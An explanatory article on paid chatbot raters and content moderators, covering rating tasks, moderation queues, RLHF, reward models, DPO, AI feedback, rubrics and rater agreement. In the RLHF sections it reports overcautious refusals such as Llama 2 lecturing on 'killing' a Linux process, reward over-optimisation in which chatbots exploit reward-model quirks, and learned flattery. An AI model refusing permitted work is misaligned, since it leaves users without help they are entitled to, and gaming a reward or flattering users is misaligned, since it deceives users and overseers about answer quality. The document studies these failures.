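# Human reviewers in chatbot training and content moderation

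## What do human reviewers do for chatbots and online platforms?

Companies pay human reviewers to judge content. Raters score, compare or rewrite a chatbot's answers so its developer can measure how good they are or train the chatbot to give better ones. Moderators decide whether a post, video or conversation breaks an online service's rules. Software now does part of both jobs, and much of it was trained on reviewers' earlier decisions.

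### A rater compares two answers

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, gives an unusually full account of a rater's task. It was released with more than 40,000 comparisons and the instructions that the raters followed. Raters see a conversation that ends in a user's request, along with two answers from different models. They must flag and skip some requests, including those for medical advice, legal advice or unsafe content. Otherwise, they score each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness. They may look up facts with a search engine but may not use a chatbot.

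The rater then compares the two answers on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", recorded as a number between −3 and 3. The scale has no option for a tie, but the rater can declare both answers invalid. The rater also gives a reason for the choice in 10 to 50 words, in addition to scoring each answer separately and writing a longer explanation of each helpfulness score.

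Raters usually do not know whose answers they are reading. In the evaluation for *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), the researchers hid the models' names, reshuffled the labels A and B for every question, and told raters to judge content rather than presentation.

Commercial raters describe doing much the same task in less time. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reposted an investigation by The Guardian's Varsha Bansal. She interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters for Google's Gemini chatbot. One received a prompt and two sample answers, chose the answer that better fitted the guidelines, and marked any violations. Another said that the time allowed for each task had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, during which they had to read, check and rate about 500 words per answer.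 These raters also could not skip what they did not understand. In December 2024, Google told its contractors to rate the parts of a prompt they could follow and add a note about the rest.

### A moderator judges a video

A moderator's case often begins with a complaint. According to *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, a user who reports a video typically has to say which rule it seems to break by choosing from a list. Automated systems flag other videos. Reported and flagged videos go into a queue for review, and other users can usually still watch them while they wait.

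Gebrekidan (2026), in *Unveiling*, interviewed eleven people who did this and related work for TikTok in London. They had to watch each video to the end, mostly at double speed, and decide which rule applied. Their target was 172 videos an hour, or about 21 seconds each. They also said they had a minute to consult the guidelines. They could not have taken that long on every video at that pace, so presumably most decisions took seconds and a few took longer. Because the sample was small and a trade union supported the research, the figures describe these workers' experience, not moderation in general.

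TikTok uses software to mark suspicious objects, such as weapons, in video frames for moderators. Meta's *How review teams are trained* lists a searchable copy of the rules and a tool that highlights slurs by region among its reviewers' aids. Moderators also have to tag the rule that a video breaks. According to a lawsuit against TikTok, reported by Michigan Public (2022), the number of these tags rose from 20 to 100, including one for videos showing a minor's torso. If the moderator finds a violation, the service takes the video down and may also suspend the account. Moderators pass difficult cases to a more senior colleague, which is called escalation.

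A chatbot rater chooses the better of two answers, even if both are bad, while a content moderator decides whether a single item breaks a rule. The moderator's decision immediately affects the person who posted the item, but a single rating has no effect that a user would notice.

### From guidelines to training data

Human reviewers follow the same process in chatbot training and content moderation. They work through a queue of items and judge each one using written guidelines. Their judgments are then checked for quality and often reused to train software.

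The guidelines reviewers follow are longer than the rules users see. Ofcom found that some services write internal versions with extra definitions, exceptions and examples, and may never publish them. A small edit to these guidelines can reverse a reviewer's decision. One Gemini rater told The Guardian that the model was once barred from using racial slurs at all, but that from February 2025 it could repeat a slur if the user had typed it first. Google said its hate speech policies had not changed.

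Quality checks take several forms. For the Nvidia data, three to five people judged every pair independently. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. GlobalLogic gave the same case to a second rater and called a meeting if the two disagreed; one worker said that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the answer. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told The Guardian that people with more cultural capital, such as education, or more motivation may sway the group's decision and so skew the results. At TikTok, Gebrekidan reports, quality analysts settle disagreements, and moderators whose accuracy falls below 90 percent three times in a row risk losing their jobs. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* describes regular audits of a sample of decisions, partly to find gaps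 in the rules, and Microsoft's *Reviewer training* mentions similar periodic checks. In a study of outsourced moderation, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) found that disputes with quality reviewers took up time and soured the workplace.

Reviewers' judgments are also used to train classifiers, programs that assign content to a category, usually with a score for how likely the category is to be right. Engineers train a classifier on posts that people have labelled until its predictions match the labels, then let it score new posts. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, make it less visible or send it to a person. A new classifier starts with low confidence, so moderators make the final decision. Each decision becomes another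 training example, and after thousands of them the classifier becomes more accurate. Once its score for a post is high enough, the service can act without human review.

Meta stated in 2024 that it uses every reviewer's decision in this way. It also said it changed which posts moderators see partly because many of their decisions did little to improve its software. Moderators used to spend most of their time on users' reports, many of them about plainly harmless posts. Meta now puts severe, fast-spreading and probably violating posts first. The queue is therefore partly a way of choosing training data, and it leaves people with the cases that software handles worst. Meta's example is a screenshot of a false health headline beside a nearly identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. A classifier may remove both images or neither, although a person can easily see the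 difference.

Platforms can also moderate posts with a large language model (LLM), the kind of model that underlies chatbots. Because it has learned from vast amounts of text, an LLM can apply a policy described in words without first seeing thousands of posts labelled for that rule. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta has begun testing such tools for moderation. People still write the policies and check the results, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*.

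Companies can also use ratings to train chatbots, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a chatbot towards answers that raters would probably prefer. According to a magazine article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use RLHF. Yet Google told The Guardian that ratings from its suppliers' workers help to measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Both statements can be true, since a company may train on some ratings and use others only for measurement. Raters often cannot tell which kind they are producing, and one said that she and her colleagues had no idea how Google used their work.

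### Counting mistakes

Suppose that a classifier sorts 100 posts, of which ten really break the rules.

| | Breaks the rules | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier removes it | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Classifier leaves it up | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The four acceptable posts that it removes are false positives, and the two violating posts that it misses are false negatives. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, here 8 out of 12, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of all violating posts that the classifier caught, here 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. Raising one tends to lower the other. For example, if the service removed only the six highest-scoring posts, and all six were violations, precision would rise to 100 percent and recall would fall to 60 percent.

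Accuracy alone is a poor guide when violations are rare. This classifier judges 94 posts correctly, compared with 90 for a program that removes nothing.

Prevalence is the share of content that breaks the rules, commonly measured by posts or by views. Among the 100 posts, it is 10 percent. Platforms more often use views. Facebook's "prevalence" and YouTube's "violative view rate" both estimate the share of views that go to violating content. Suppose the service removes its twelve posts before anyone sees them, and the other 88 collect 10,000 views, 500 of them on the two violations. Prevalence is then 5 percent by views and 2.3 percent by posts still online.

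The table also takes for granted that someone knows which posts "really" break the rules. In practice that someone is usually another reviewer, which is why inter-rater agreement matters: how often independent reviewers give the same judgment on the same item. Imagine two moderators who each remove ten of the 100 posts, six of them the same. They agree on 92 posts. But two people who each removed ten posts at random would already agree on about 82, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

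κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the Nvidia comparisons, Wang and colleagues report 0.89, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They calculated it after removing outlying judgments and the most disputed pairs, so it mainly reflects agreement in the cleaned data. People's own preferences can also change between sessions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons.

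### How the two jobs grew

On the early internet, users wrote the rules of their own communities and appointed "superusers" to enforce them, according to OSHwiki, an encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency. Volunteers still moderate Reddit's communities, Discord and Wikipedia, and on some platforms users write notes that add context to misleading posts. The term "reviewer" excludes both groups because they are unpaid and don't work to an employer's targets.

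Paid moderation became an industry in the 2010s, when platforms hired contractors whose offices resembled call centres, often in low-wage countries. Moderation became a public issue in 2017, after people broadcast a series of violent events on social media, some of them live. Fortune (2018) reported that by March 2018 Facebook had 7,500 moderators and YouTube planned to hire more than 10,000 people.

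When the pandemic left fewer moderators available in early 2020, some services relied more on automatic removal. That August, Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) called the role of technology the biggest change in moderation and described systems that made decisions automatically when a violation was highly likely. The reliance on automation continued after the pandemic. In the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, automated systems made 94.1 percent of TikTok's removals in the EU without human review.

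Chatbot rating began with small teams. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to roughly 33,000. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, its competitors needed far more raters. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cited a Bloomberg report that thousands of outsourced workers were reviewing answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor. GlobalLogic began in 2023 with 25 of its more specialised "super raters" and expanded to almost 2,000, workers told The Guardian, before layoffs in 2025 cut its raters of all kinds to about 1,500.

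### How many reviewers there are

Nobody knows how many people work as human reviewers. OSHwiki explains that labour statistics have no separate code for the occupation, that chains of subcontractors hide the workers, and that the large platforms are reluctant to disclose headcounts.

The usual estimate of the number of moderators worldwide comes from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is content moderation?* (2024), which suggests that the total "may be in the hundreds of thousands". It cites about 15,000 moderators at Meta and more than 40,000 people working on moderation at TikTok. These two companies are probably among the largest employers of moderators, but together they account for only about 55,000, so the estimate depends on many smaller services whose moderators no one has counted.

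Counts of human moderators can go out of date quickly as platforms cut their numbers. TikTok has to report how many moderators it has for the EU under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes online services disclose how they moderate. It had 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Euronews, 2024) and 3,738 in the first half of 2026 (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use fewer outside moderators.

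Figures for raters are even weaker. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on the Nvidia comparisons alone, though that total includes people regardless of how long they stayed. The American union CWA refers to "tens of thousands" of data workers who train and test AI systems, a group that also includes people who rate search results. Adding raters to moderators would count some people twice, because the jobs overlap. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, joined GlobalLogic as a "writing analyst" and began by rating Gemini's summaries. Eventually her whole job was to flag violent and sexual material that the model produced.

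## How do human ratings change what a chatbot says?

A rating changes a chatbot only if the developer uses it in training. In the original form of RLHF, the developer first trains a language model to imitate answers that people have written. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters prefer, and finally adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in 2022. Developers have since changed nearly every step, often by replacing people with AI systems, but the newer methods are easier to understand as variations on the original.

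### Learning from written answers

After its first stage of training, a language model can only continue a text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes typing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" into Llama 3.1, a Meta model trained only to continue text. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about John McCain and the governor of Florida, along with scraps of web-page clutter. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3, a chatbot that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

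Supervised training on written answers teaches a model this question-and-answer format. For the first version of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues needed their contractors to write the questions as well as the answers, because customers seldom sent instructions to its predecessor, GPT-3. Some contractors made up tasks, and others wrote requests to match the uses that companies had described when they joined OpenAI's waiting list. Later, most prompts came from customers trying out early versions of the model.

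Training goes through each written answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At every position the model gives a probability to each possible next token. The training loss, a number that engineers try to make as small as possible, is

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the written answer | prompt and answer so far)

Engineers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the person's answer more probable. They leave the prompt out of this calculation because the model should learn to write answers, not users' questions.

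Ouyang and colleagues trained their model on the same set of written answers 16 times. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting answers it had not seen, which is normally a reason to stop training. Yet raters preferred the results of the later passes, so how well the model predicted written answers was an imperfect measure of quality.

Another limit of imitation is that it gives the model one answer to copy and none to avoid. People can also compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The preferred answer doesn't have to be correct, only better than the alternative.

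### From comparisons to a score

InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. Comparisons from the same prompt overlapped heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model memorised them in a single pass, so the researchers had to process all the pairs from each prompt together.

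The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number. To turn two such numbers into a prediction, developers usually use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function σ turns their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one comparison is

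loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73 percent chance that a rater will prefer A. If the rater prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater prefers B, the loss is about 1.31. Training then raises B's score and lowers A's, by a bigger step than if the prediction had been right.

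Only the difference between two scores matters, because adding 100 to both would leave every prediction unchanged. To set a reference point, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

The reward model picked the answer a rater preferred about 72 percent of the time, and about 70 percent of the time for raters whose judgments it had not been trained on. Two raters agreed only 73 percent of the time, so the model was not obviously worse than another rater at predicting a rater's choice.

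This step discards a lot of information. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which answer they preferred. The formula also assumes that one number can describe how good an answer is. If half of the raters firmly want short answers and the other half firmly want long ones, a reward model without information about who is asking will give both kinds the same score, as it would if no rater cared about length.

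### Training the chatbot on the score

The last stage needs prompts but no raters. InstructGPT wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. The chatbot's training objective was, in its basic form,

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is the chatbot's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the average over many prompts and answers. π is the chatbot in training, represented by the probability of each answer it might give, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

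KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot has drifted from that copy. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the chatbot's own answers. The developer chooses the number β, which sets how heavily drift is penalized. Suppose β is 0.1 and the chatbot has become 20 times as likely as before to write a certain answer, which scores 1.2. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20, about 0.3, which leaves 0.9. A plainer answer that scores 1.0 and is no more likely than before has no penalty, so it now scores higher.

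Developers need the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that raters compared. Without it, training can push the chatbot towards odd text that scores well. Lambert calls this over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls. His examples include chatbots that repeated rare tokens because of a quirk in the reward model, and the stock phrases of early chatbots, such as "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model". Raters' own errors, including a liking for flattery, can also affect the score. The penalty slows over-optimisation but cannot prevent it, because the score only approximates what the developer wants.

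The size of β also determines how strongly training exaggerates the raters' preferences. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to the objective:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

In the earlier example, answer A scored 1.2 and answer B scored 0.2. If the model was at first equally likely to write either, the ideal trained chatbot would write A rather than B 73 percent of the time with β at 1, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. The figure rises to 88 percent with β at 0.5 and to above 99.99 percent with β at 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, but the solution explains how a preference that just over a quarter of raters do not share can become something a chatbot does almost every time.

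Developers usually repeat this process. As the chatbot changes, old comparisons describe answers it no longer gives, so developers collect new ones on its latest output. Lambert describes a fairly small contract for such data, worth around $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Developers throw out more of the early batches, while buyer and supplier are still working out the instructions. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week, but sometimes it doesn't.

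### What InstructGPT achieved

The screening test for InstructGPT's contractors measured how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted harmful answers. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

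The supervised and reinforcement learning stages both improved the ratings. Raters ranked the models trained on both written answers and comparisons highest, followed by the model trained only on written answers, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, and plain GPT-3.

Many of the judges were the same contractors whose preferences had shaped the model, which could have made the test circular. To check, the researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The check is useful but narrow, because both groups came from the same suppliers and over 96 percent of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

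Raters preferred InstructGPT, but it did not improve on every measure. When a task required it to stick to a given text, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But the small InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. When the prompt asked for respectful answers, InstructGPT wrote about 25 percent fewer toxic ones than GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. It also got worse at some academic language tasks, such as translation. The researchers recovered most of that loss by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text.

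Some of this reflects the raters' instructions. During training, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other aims, but for the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

People disagreed about how much the ratings mattered overall. In the magazine article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni called targeted human feedback "the single most impactful change" behind the chatbots of the time, and said that companies played it down. InstructGPT supports Luccioni on usefulness to people, but provides less evidence about knowledge, most of which comes from the text a model is first trained on. Lambert similarly thinks that RLHF mainly affects style and adds a smaller amount of ability, though he rejects the view that later training as a whole is cosmetic.

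### Training without a reward model

This process requires the developer to run several large models at once, and the reinforcement learning can be unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

Their trick is to run the exact solution backwards. If the ideal chatbot follows from the scores, then the scores can be worked out from the chatbot: an answer's score is β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences, that extra quantity cancels. The developer can therefore train the chatbot on the raters' comparisons directly:

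loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the one the rater rejected. At the start, the chatbot and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training then makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.41 with β at 0.5. Training changes the chatbot more for pairs that it still ranks in the wrong order. When the researchers left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

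In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the standard reinforcement learning method at summarising and single-turn dialogue. According to Lambert, no influential model used DPO until the autumn of 2023, when developers discovered that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments to the model at each step. It then became common among groups that publish their models and could not afford the full reinforcement learning process. He reports that reinforcement learning still tends to give better results. Raters do the same task for either method, since DPO needs the same comparisons.

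### Feedback from an AI

Other developers kept the reward model but replaced human raters with an AI model. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers trained a chatbot to be harmless using a short list of written principles instead of human labels for harm. The model drafted an answer, criticised it against one of the principles and rewrote it, repeating this several times. The researchers used the final versions for supervised training. Next, an AI model compared pairs of answers and chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers trained the reward model on those choices, then used it for reinforcement learning as usual.

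The researchers wanted a chatbot that would explain why it objected to a request instead of evading it, as their earlier one had tended to do. They also wanted to make changes faster. To change a rule, the developer can edit a sentence and generate new comparisons without sending raters back to work. This concentrates human influence in the few people who write the principles, whose choices replace the judgments of many raters over thousands of cases. However, the principles are short enough for outsiders to read and dispute.

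Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of an AI comparison at less than a cent. He describes human data as noisy but with little bias, and AI data as consistent but biased. Noise averages out over enough comparisons, but the chatbot learns a consistent bias. For example, AI judges tend to rate their own answers above those of other models. Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first, and says that leading companies still regard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Some researchers send the hardest cases to people and the rest to an AI. Nobody outside the companies knows what mixture of human and AI feedback the best chatbots use.

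### Answers a program can check

For some questions, a program can check the answer, so the developer doesn't need people's opinions. The program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code through a set of tests. The result replaces the reward model's score. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that comes from the work on Tülu 3 in late 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used it on a much larger scale to train R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

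Confident prose does not affect a program's check, so the chatbot cannot raise its score just by sounding right, though it can still get the right answer for bad reasons. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that the method works only where a verifiable answer exists. Someone can check whether every sentence of a poem about a goldfish starts with the letter g, but there is no verifiable answer to whether the poem is good. DeepSeek therefore finished R1's training with a mixture of checkable problems and reward models based on preferences.

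### Rubrics

Rubrics extend part of this approach to open-ended questions. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each of them. Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its hard rules require, among other things, exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Its softer principles concern clear and engaging language.

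The criteria usually carry weights. Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an answer meets the first and the last. A simple scoring rule gives it 7 out of 10, and reinforcement learning can use that number as the reward. Some rubrics also subtract points for common mistakes.

The approach spread in 2025 with papers such as *Rubrics as Rewards*. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes one project that trained models of 4 billion to 235 billion parameters using criteria written by experts. The models also improved at tasks they had not practised. The survey also reports uses for rubrics in mathematics, where they can penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

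Whether rubrics work better than comparisons is less clear. *JudgmentBench* (2026) cites research in which chatbots trained on rubrics followed instructions better than those trained with reward models built from preferences. It adds that researchers have rarely been able to compare the two methods fairly, because they lacked rubrics and comparisons by the same experts on the same tasks.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used people's choices between reports to train a model that writes rubrics. Rubrics tailored to each question predicted those choices better than a general rubric written by people, but even the best version got only about 65 percent of them right. Adding an AI's ratings of the rubrics' quality to the training signal raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, so nearly all of the useful information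 came from the human choices.

### What people still supply

People now write a much smaller share of the answers that chatbots imitate. InstructGPT's supervised training relied on answers written by contractors, whereas Tülu 3's used around a million examples, most of them written by other AI models. Lambert thinks AI has largely replaced people in writing these answers, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

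Developers still need people to say what a good answer is. The most general descriptions are in the documents that set out how a chatbot should behave. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec", and Anthropic has replaced its short list of principles with a longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Outsiders can compare a chatbot's behaviour with its developer's published intentions, but they mostly don't know how hard each company works to make its model comply.

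People write rubrics for individual questions, though AI models now write many of those used in training. *ARISE-RL* (2026) relied on six experts, three in travel planning and three in research and academic writing. Their handbook required each criterion to be a single claim that a judge could verify independently, with an explicit condition for passing. For *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research agents, experts wrote 4,014 criteria, about 20 per task. They rechecked the criteria for tasks on which the agents did suspiciously badly, and tightened criteria that proved too easy.

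Specialists also provide the answers that graders use to mark a model's work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on business-school cases using solutions derived from instructors' own. An AI marked the models' answers, and three trained graders checked its marking. The AI's mark was within ten percentage points of a human grader's in 40 percent of comparisons, while two human graders were that close to each other in 47 percent. Neither figure is high, and with only ten answers compared, the difference between them is too small to mean much.

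People must also check the AI judges, which can require more skill than the original rating. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), people spent about 500 hours deciding whether AI agents had met each criterion. Some records of the agents' work were 180 turns long, and the reviewers had to understand Python, Linux and the relevant software project. At the paper's reference rate of $49 an hour, the labour was worth about $24,500.

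Raters also test chatbots for safety. One of the Gemini raters in the article that Casilli reposted sometimes had to try to stump the model, and she also handled "sensitivity tasks", with prompts such as "when is corruption good?" Testers have to look for excessive caution too. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 became known for refusing harmless requests. When asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, it could reply with a lecture on the ethics of harming living beings. Lambert attributes such failures more to the developers' choice of data and the chatbots' settings than to RLHF itself. Researchers have since built tests for needless refusals.

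### Hired raters and ordinary users

Chatbot users can also rate answers with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath them. Unlike hired raters, these users choose whether to give a rating, and they judge a single answer to their own question by whatever standard they like.

The user has a clear advantage in knowing what the question meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters had to guess this from the prompt and might have guessed wrong. But a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user spotted an error, disliked the tone or resented a justified refusal. The people who click are also presumably not typical of those who don't.

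The two kinds of feedback also need different mathematics. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, but the Bradley–Terry formula needs a comparison between two. Developers can use methods designed for single judgments, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or ask users to compare answers. ChatGPT has at times asked users to choose between two answers. Lambert found his pair so similar that he took it as a sign of how noisy such choices are. Image generators such as Midjourney get comparisons from ordinary use, because users pick one of several pictures.

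Companies can also learn from users who never press a rating button, such as those who ask for a new answer, close the tab or type something angry. Lambert thinks these signals could bring training closer to what users want, but warns that a more specific reward can be easier for a chatbot to exploit. Some applications train on their users' feedback and others use it only to compare models, but the rating buttons look the same in both cases.

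## How reliable are raters, and which of their errors reach the chatbot?

Two raters who compare the same pair of answers often choose differently, and one rater may choose differently on another day. Much of this inconsistency does little harm, because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Shared tastes do not cancel out, so if raters lean towards longer or more flattering answers, the chatbot probably will too.

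### How often raters agree

The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found more agreement, 77.3 percent, in a second group who had not taken the first group's screening test. The first group was not unusually careless, since researchers in an earlier summarising project also agreed about 73 percent of the time when they compared summaries themselves.

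These figures sound better than they are, because two people choosing at random would agree on about half of all pairs. At 73 percent agreement, Cohen's kappa is only

κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

Kappa can also be low when raters agree on nearly everything. Two people checked the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use remembered preferences. On one check they gave the same verdict 97.75 percent of the time, yet kappa was −0.010. Almost every item passed, so chance alone would have produced 97.77 percent agreement, and the two never failed the same item.

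Some later studies found much less agreement than InstructGPT's. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, three raters agreed on 57.6 percent of comparisons on average, and kappa for each pair ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. The two who agreed least, a woman aged 18 to 24 with anxiety and a man aged 25 to 34 with no diagnosis, also differed most in background, but with only three raters that could easily be a coincidence.

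Published agreement figures depend heavily on whether the researchers removed disputed cases first. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments behind two public datasets. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, compared with 0.89 on the same version of kappa for the cleaned Nvidia comparisons.

### Why raters disagree

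Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one per pair. Errors in the answers, which one rater may have missed or taken less seriously, played a part in 14 percent of the disputes in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The length of the answers played a part in 38 percent and 44 percent, respectively. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words of advice and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person, and a rater could choose either answer without making a mistake.

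More than 75 percent of the disputes involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Sorting them also takes judgment, and when three of the researchers classified the same examples, their kappa was just under 0.6.

This explanation depends on each rater having a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that some don't. One rater saw the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another, rating how harmful requests were, gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 71 percent of raters' scores differed by 15 points or less, but 17 percent differed by more than 30.

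Weak preferences seem to be the least stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on "much better" judgments because the "slightly better" ones were too inconsistent. Its raters repeated their choice only 68 percent of the time.

Other disagreements come from people's values, and more careful raters would still have them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Working in their own country's language, participants chose between answers written to express different values. For instance, one answer to a user struggling with a loss might offer the comfort of faith, and another might say that healing takes time. Preferences varied widely within every country. By contrast, 21 AI models answering in English almost always expressed secular values and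 support for individual self-expression, which matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

Raters can choose only from the answers they are shown. When the researchers drew four answers from the same model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values 15 percent of the time on average. Such comparisons cannot show how many raters would have preferred a traditional answer.

It can be hard to tell whether raters differ because of their language or their training. Among the raters for Nvidia's later dataset, those judging answers in languages other than English more often gave cautious verdicts such as "slightly better". But a different company had recruited and managed them, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the company supplying the other raters had trained them to give firmer verdicts. Raters may also understand the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues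 point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them to repeat a rating would not expose the problem.

### Random errors and shared tastes

Suppose that 90 percent of raters would prefer answer A if they judged carefully, but slips and haste flip 20 percent of all choices at random. The share of recorded choices for A is then

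0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. The true gap is ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20, while the recorded choices give ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. The reward model therefore underestimates A's lead by about half, but it still ranks A first. Given enough comparisons, it would rank A first at any rate of random flips below 50 percent.

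The chatbot therefore learns the right preference more weakly. If it starts out equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.5, ideal training would make it choose A over B 89 percent of the time instead of 99 percent.

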